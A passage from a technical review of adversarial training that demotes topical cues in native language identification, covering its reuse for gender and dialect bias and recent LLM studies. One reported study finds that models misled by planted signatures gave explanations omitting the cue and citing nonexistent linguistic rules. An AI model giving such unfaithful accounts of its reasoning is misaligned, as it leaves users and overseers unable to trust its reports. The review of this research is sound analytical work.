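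The comparison with LO-TOP-K is less favourable to ALT-LO. In-domain, ALT-LO scored 48.8% on unmasked posts, while LO-TOP-20 scored 38.7% on posts with 20 words masked. With the same 20 words masked, ALT-LO also scored 38.7%. On the other forums, masking turned ALT-LO's one-point lead into a 0.3-point deficit. With longer lists of masked words, LO-TOP-K mostly did as well as ALT-LO or better.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ALT-LO, which had never seen placeholders in training. Masking also deletes a word completely, even when the word helps identify the writer's first language, which an adversary might avoid doing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these deletions are why LO-TOP-K got slightly worse as the list grew. But if ALT-LO had learned much more about style than a classifier trained on masked text, it should have shown at least some advantage in this comparison, and it didn't.

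Masking and adversarial training both use the log-odds scores to find topical words, so the scores may be useful even if the adversarial training adds little. Masking is much simpler, and researchers still use it. In 2026, Uluslu and colleagues masked place names, nationalities, personal names and non-English words before asking a language model to identify the writer's native language. Kumar and colleagues report no masking baseline on the TOEFL essays, the one dataset where ALT-LO beat NO-ADV out of domain.

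### Which words the classifiers used

Kumar and colleagues also listed the words that mattered most to each Reddit classifier, first by attention. Their encoder produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state, and takes a weighted average of these vectors. The attention weights are positive and sum to 1, and the network computes them separately for each text. Kumar and colleagues averaged each word's weight over the test set.

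The NO-ADV list begins with "sweden", "france", "greece" and other names of countries, nationalities and languages. The ALT-LO list begins with "the", "in", "to", "of" and similar words, along with a few punctuation marks. The LO-TOP-50 list mixes the two kinds, with "eu" and "uk" alongside "because" and "have". Kumar and colleagues see the ALT-LO list as a sign of style, because prepositions and articles are hard for learners of English.

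Because researchers disagreed over whether attention explains a classifier's decisions, Kumar et al. made a second set of lists using saliency, which measures how strongly the probability of the predicted label would respond to a small change in a word's input vector. They computed each word's saliency as a gradient, then rescaled the values within each text to sum to 1. The method comes from *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019), which used it to match words in a sentence to words in its translation.

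By this measure too, the NO-ADV list is all countries, nationalities and languages. But the ALT-LO list now starts with "the", "of", "to", "i", "a", "in", "greece", "romania", "france", "finland". Six of its 18 entries are geographical, including "french" and "finnish" further down. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method failed to demote some of these terms.

The lists can differ because attention applies to hidden states, and a hidden state can contain information about words other than its own. The encoder reads in both directions, so the state for "in" in "in greece" can contain information about "greece". The classifier could then give most of its attention to "in" and still base its decision on Greece. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make this point in general and recommend using saliency to find the words that matter, since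 it covers the whole path from input to prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had measured the disagreement between attention and a gradient-based measure in classifiers of the same type. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.37 for classifying film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, as one would expect if the mixing of words in the hidden states causes much of the disagreement.

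Noah Smith, who co-wrote *Topics to Avoid*, had reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), which found that attention weights only roughly predict which hidden states matter to the classifier. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) notes that attention sometimes falls on commas and full stops, and argues that the pattern of weights can itself carry information to later parts of the network. The question mark and ampersand in the ALT-LO list may be an example of this.

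Saliency also has weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova explain that a plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, which can differ from how much the word contributed to it, and that gradients can shrink towards zero in a well-fitted network. Here, though, the saliency list and the masking test both indicate that ALT-LO still used place names.

Neither list shows how the classifier used the function words. Connecting them to native language would require a test, such as checking whether deleting articles from a post makes the classifier more likely to predict "Polish". Kumar and colleagues left a more detailed analysis for future work.

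Kumar et al. discuss one post, the comment on Polish history that NO-ADV attributed to a Polish speaker and ALT-LO correctly attributed to a Swedish speaker. They print it with the TOEFL results, but it must come from Reddit, because the TOEFL data include neither Polish nor Swedish. They suggest that ALT-LO picked up signs of non-fluency such as "we would been". This is a better clue than they suggest, because Swedish allows speakers to drop the equivalent of "have" in this construction, so *vi skulle varit* is literally "we would been". However, they didn't test whether the phrase affected the prediction. The writer also says "we" when discussing a war with Poland, so the topic alone could suggest a Swede.

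A single post can't establish a pattern, and NO-ADV was more accurate overall on both Reddit test sets. It classified about 1,200 more posts correctly than ALT-LO in-domain and about 900 more out-of-domain.

### Missing tests and baselines

An external attacker, trained to predict the topic vector from the representation, would have measured directly how much topic information remained. Because a writer's native language helps to predict the topic vector, the fairest test would be to train attackers on the representations from both NO-ADV and ALT-LO and compare how well they recover the vectors among writers with the same native language.

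The paper also reports a single figure for each model and dataset, without showing how much it varies between runs. Neural networks start from random values, and ALT-LO adds more randomness by creating new adversaries and drawing from the pool. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether chance explains differences like the 2.1 points on the TOEFL essays, or the single point between ALT-LO and ALT-LDA on unseen Reddit forums.

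ALT-LO may also have had an advantage on TOEFL, because its number of training rounds may have been chosen using the test essays. Kumar and colleagues chose this number on validation data, but they do not specify which essays they used for validation, and they tested on the TOEFL development set. NO-ADV could not have benefited in the same way, because it has no such rounds to tune.

The gradient-reversal baseline is too weak to support a conclusion about training methods. Guessing among eleven languages gives 9.1%, so GR-LO, at 12.7%, had barely learned the task. If λ were 0 instead of 0.2, the encoder would receive no gradient from the adversary, and GR-LO would train like NO-ADV, which scores about 62% in-domain. Smaller values of λ should therefore have given much better results than 12.7%, and some might have done about as well as ALT-LO. Elazar and Goldberg used λ = 1 by default and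 lost at most three points on their main tasks, though their problem was easier because the attributes they removed were binary and unrelated to the label.

A comparison with the method of Landeiro and colleagues would also have been informative. The method needs out-of-domain texts, and the Reddit collection has plenty of them.

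## How did the method fare on other tasks, and do current language models still use such cues?

In 2020, Tsvetkov's group reused the method twice, first to look for gender bias in online comments and then to reduce racial bias in hate speech detection.

### Gender bias in Facebook comments

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, trained a classifier to predict the gender of the person a Facebook comment addresses. They reasoned that if the classifier can do this with high confidence from the comment alone, the comment may well contain bias. The comments were replies to 412 members of the US Congress and 105 other public figures, such as actresses and tennis players.

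The confounds in this task are traits of the addressees that happen to correlate with gender. The data included 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players but only 29,000 to one male player, so a classifier could learn that "tennis" indicates a woman. Nobody can list all such traits in advance, and some belong to only one person.

Field and Tsvetkov therefore changed the topic vector so that each entry stood for one addressee instead of a native language, which in 2019 had also been the label. They computed how strongly each word was associated with comments to each addressee, then combined these scores using the 2019 formula, weighting each addressee by their share of the comments. The vector had 240 entries for the politicians and 63 for the public figures.

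This change reduces the conflict between removing the confound and keeping the label. The new vector still reveals gender, because each addressee has a gender, but that is at most one bit, while identifying one person out of 240 can take almost eight. Adversarial training should therefore act mostly on cues that identify individuals.

They tested the classifiers on comments to people who did not appear in the training data. The table gives accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall for comments to women. The last row, calculated from the gender balance of the test sets, shows what a classifier would score by always predicting the more common gender.

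| Classifier | Public figures, accuracy (%) | Public figures, F1 | Politicians, accuracy (%) | Politicians, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without demotion | 63.8 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 23.2 |
| With demotion | 65.1 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 17.4 |
| Always the more common gender | 64.1 | 78.1 | 82 | 0 |

Field and Tsvetkov took the higher accuracy as a sign that the classifier had learned about comments to women in general rather than about particular women, but this is doubtful for the politicians. Accuracy rose because the classifier with demotion answered "man" more often, and men received 82% of the test comments. It assigned about 10% of comments to women, down from about 17% without demotion, and found only 13.4% of the comments to women, down from 22.4%. Its average accuracy, giving equal weight to comments to women and comments to men, was about 52% with demotion and 53% without it.

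The results were better when Field and Tsvetkov combined demotion with propensity matching. Matching balances the training data by pairing posts by women with posts by men that a second classifier rates as equally likely to come from a woman. Adding demotion to matching raised accuracy from 56.0% to 59.7% for public figures and from 46.7% to 51.4% for politicians, and F1 rose slightly for both. Accuracy was still lower than that of the classifiers trained without matching, but Field and Tsvetkov had expected matching to make the task harder, and they cared more about being able to trust the predictions than about accuracy.

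They also deleted words from the comments one at a time to see which ones the classifier relied on. In the politicians' training data, the influential words still included state names, much as ALT-LO had still relied on "greece" and "romania". They concluded that the method reduces the influence of confounds but that "more work is needed to eliminate them entirely".

### Dialect in hate speech detection

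*Topics to Avoid* argued that relying on confounds is unfair but did not measure fairness. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) measured it for a different task, by how often a classifier flags harmless tweets in African American English. People who label tweets for training are more likely to call a tweet abusive if it is in this dialect, and classifiers learn this from them.

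The confound here was known in advance, so they needed no topic vector. They used an existing program to label each tweet's dialect and kept only the alternating training. They also added a weight, α, to the encoder's loss:

$$\alpha\cdot \text{classification loss}+(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{adversarial loss}$$

The 2019 version weighted the two terms equally. Xia and colleagues settled on α = 0.05, which gives the adversarial term 19 times the weight of the other. A large α led to overfitting, and a value near zero severely reduced accuracy at detecting hate speech.

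They trained on two collections of labelled tweets, FDCL18 (100,000 tweets) and DWMW17 (25,000). For each, they tested on the collection's African American English tweets that annotators had labelled harmless, and on 20,000 tweets from a separate collection, BROD16, all of which they assumed were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly flagged as offensive, no adversary (%) | Wrongly flagged as offensive, with adversary (%) |
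|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 | FDCL18 | 20.94 | 17.69 |
| FDCL18 | BROD16 | 16.44 | 14.29 |
| DWMW17 | DWMW17 | 38.27 | 42.59 |
| DWMW17 | BROD16 | 23.68 | 24.34 |

With FDCL18, the adversary reduced false alarms on both test sets but lowered overall accuracy by about one point. False alarms became more common with DWMW17. Xia and colleagues explain that annotators had labelled 97% of the African American English tweets in the DWMW17 test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to test on. A rise of four points is therefore about two tweets.

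That accounts for the third row of the table but not the fourth, where the rate also rose slightly on 20,000 tweets. The training data are a likelier cause. If nearly every tweet in the dialect is labeled "toxic", as in the test set, the classifier has few non-toxic examples from which to learn to tell the dialect from toxicity, and the encoder can't hide the dialect without also losing evidence about toxicity. In FDCL18 the figure was 71%, so a larger share of the tweets in the dialect were non-toxic.

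The test is also incomplete, because Xia and colleagues define unfairness as a difference in false alarm rates between groups but report the rate only for African American English. A classifier that became more lenient with everyone would also lower that rate, without necessarily narrowing the gap.

Xia and colleagues also tried several adversaries, as Kumar and colleagues had in 2019. These removed more information about dialect from the representation than a single adversary, but did not reliably reduce false alarms or improve accuracy. Xia and colleagues suggest that Kumar and colleagues needed several because they were demoting ten attributes at once rather than one. This is plausible, but neither group varied the number of attributes to test it.

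Extra adversaries may also add little because they are too alike. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) used gradient reversal with three adversaries and added a penalty when their internal representations overlapped. Their classifier predicted the sentiment of tweets after training on data in which sentiment correlated with dialect. They measured the gap between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier correctly recognised positive tweets. Averaged over ten runs, the gap was 31.8 points with no adversary, 13.0 with one, 12.0 with three ordinary adversaries and 8.4 with three trained with the penalty. Accuracy on balanced test data rose from 71.6% with no adversary to 74.5% with three adversaries and the penalty.

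A simple classifier could still read the dialect from the representation 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping most of their encoder fixed during training. Xia and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with less dialect information in the representation but no gain in fairness. How much information an attacker can recover from a representation is therefore a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on that information.

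### Native language identification with large language models

Researchers now mostly use large language models for native language identification, often without any task-specific training. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the 1,100 test essays of TOEFL11, the original TOEFL collection. GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's native language for 91.7% of them. The previous record was 89.0%, from a system that fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each language. NO-ADV, the ordinary classifier from the 2019 paper, had scored about 62% on similar essays.

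Without training on labelled essays, a model can't learn the quirks of a particular collection, such as which group wrote about credit cards. But it can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, as a shortcut for guessing a writer's native language. Balancing the training essays has no effect on that kind of shortcut.

The best recent results come from Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*. Instead of asking a model for the answer, they measured how well it predicts the essay under each possible answer. For each candidate language $\ell$ they wrote a short introduction $c_\ell$, which states that an English learner with that first language wrote the following text. They then added up the log probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the essay:

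$$S(\ell,x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid c_\ell, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The predicted language is the one with the highest score. This resembles the 2019 paper's topic vector, except that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, so its scores can reflect grammar and phrasing as well as topic. An essay about Tokyo, for example, presumably becomes more probable after an introduction that mentions Japanese.

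To limit this, Uluslu and colleagues first masked place names, nationalities, personal names and non-English words. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, then scored 96.0% on 900 TOEFL essays by native speakers of nine languages. It scored 92.0% on 450 essays from Write & Improve, a website for English learners, and 84.1% on 270 transcripts of English spoken by native speakers of six languages. The TOEFL essays may have been in Llama's training data, but the other two sets were not public when Meta released the model.

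An essay can reveal a country without naming it, so high accuracy after masking doesn't prove that the model relies on style. Uluslu and colleagues provided better evidence by applying the same masking and testing GPT-4o as the classifier on edited essays. It correctly classified 88.9% of the original Write & Improve essays, and 85.1% after human experts had corrected the grammar. After another model had paraphrased the essays, accuracy fell to 28.7%. The paraphrases largely kept the meaning, so a classifier that depended on subject matter should have kept much of its accuracy. GPT-4o must therefore have relied mostly on wording, and much of the wording it relied on was not grammatical error. Some cultural content probably remained, and the researchers suggest this is one reason accuracy on paraphrased essays by Hindi speakers was still 46%.

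This evidence of style may be getting scarcer as people use better writing tools. Utami and Sasano trained a classifier to identify authors' native languages from English scientific abstracts. Its eight classes included American and British English. Its accuracy was 72.8% on abstracts from 2015 and earlier but 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. If wording becomes a weaker clue to a writer's first language, classifiers may rely more on content.

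### Misleading hints

Language models can thus identify native languages without obvious topical cues, but they may still use them when they are available. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* by adding false cues. They took 440 TOEFL essays by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish and asked language models for each writer's native language. The prompt told the models to disregard names, addresses, institutions, locations and cultural references.

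They then added a hint to the end of each essay, either a signature or a stereotype. The signatures gave a name and the address of a language school, such as Giulia Rossi of the Milan English Academy. The stereotypes were short personal remarks, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar and never ordering a cappuccino in the afternoon. A hint could match the writer's real native language or suggest one of the other three.

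Uluslu and colleagues compared three ways of using the models. In the simplest, a model read the essay and answered directly. In the second, they first masked the names of people, places and organisations. The third split the work among several agents, which are copies of the model with separate instructions. One agent listed syntax errors, another listed errors in single words, and a third listed misused idioms and literal translations. Their instructions did not state the purpose of the analysis. A final agent combined the three reports and named the writer's native language.

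The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B as F1 averaged over the four languages, which is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced.

| Hint added to the essay | Direct prompt | Names masked | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Correct signature | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| Correct stereotype | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| Misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
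| Misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

A single false signature reduced the score from 96.5 to 24.6, even though the model was told to ignore it. The model apparently followed the signature in most cases and the essay in a minority, rather than guessing at random, which would also give about 25. Always following the signature would give zero. Kimi K2, another large open model, did about as badly. The models' explanations for their answers did not mention the signature and often cited linguistic rules that don't exist.

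Masking solved the problem of the signatures by removing the name and address, but it left the stereotypes in place because a remark about cappuccino contains no names. Every method that starts from a list of words or types of word to remove has this weakness, including LO-TOP-K, the masking baseline of 2019. An adversary could in principle do better, because it acts on the whole representation. But the 2019 adversary learned from topic vectors, which also treat words one by one, so it might miss a stereotype made up of ordinary words.

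The separate agents scored between 73 and 75 whatever the hint. Their scores varied more on 400 Write & Improve essays, where a misleading stereotype lowered the score from 62.2 to 58.3 and a correct one raised it to 71.6. Some of the hints evidently still reached the final agent. It is also unclear why using separate agents works. Uluslu and colleagues write that the final agent never sees the essay, but the prompt in their appendix includes it. If they ran the prompt as printed, hiding the essay can't explain the stable scores.

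Both this system and ALT-LO trade peak accuracy for stability, but on very different terms. ALT-LO gave up less than four points on in-domain Reddit posts and roughly halved the damage from masking the top 20 words. The agents gave up almost 23 points on unmodified TOEFL essays and removed nearly all the effect of the hints. (The tests differ, since masking takes away a true cue and a misleading hint adds a false one.)

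Uluslu and colleagues argue that the lower score may be more realistic, because cultural cues in ordinary essays inflate the higher one. Names can't explain most of the gap, since masking them in unmodified essays lowered the score by only 0.1 points. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the final agent has little evidence when an essay is well written, because the first three agents report only errors. If so, much of the accuracy was lost because the agents left out real traces of the writer's native language, which is also a risk with adversarial training.

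The hints are artificial. Learners rarely end an exam essay with a signature from the wrong country, and cultural references usually match the traces of a writer's first language. The experiment used only one signature and one stereotype per language, both at the end of the text, where they stand out. The results show how easily someone could mislead these models on purpose, which matters in forensic work, but not how often the models make mistakes on ordinary essays. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

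### Content cues in other recent work

Classifiers trained on labelled texts still rely on topic as a shortcut, as Kumar and colleagues described. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. When the two translations supplied different passages, so that content alone could identify the translation, the model was 94.9% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 55.3%, barely above chance, on test data with the same passages from both translations. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored about 87% on either test.

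Liu and colleagues then tried to match passages to their counterparts in another translation using only the classifier's internal representation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time when content had predicted the label in training, and less than 10% when it had not. Ordinary training, without an adversary, therefore discarded most of the content when it didn't help predict the label. Native language identification has no such parallel texts, but giving all groups the same essay prompts partly controls for content. Nicholls and Alperin (2025), in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on TOEFL11 essays significantly improved accuracy on Reddit comments, so at least some of what the models learned was not specific to the essay prompts.

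Evidence on the strongest current models comes from a related task, naming the individual who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could do this from topic alone. They gave it five keywords describing each of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named an author of 12% of the papers from the keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it. Style doesn't account for all of the difference, since a full paper also contains more detailed content and sometimes citations of the authors' own work.

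Paraphrasing also hid authorship less well than it had hidden native languages. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 34.7% of 120 papers before paraphrasing and 31.4% after it. For Reddit comments, the figures were 16.8% and 10.4%. This suggests that the model relies heavily on content, which is legitimate evidence for identifying an author. In practice, models mix evidence from content and style. When Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on wellbeing, it cited the reviewer's description of their own field and their reading of a specialist debate, along with British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax".
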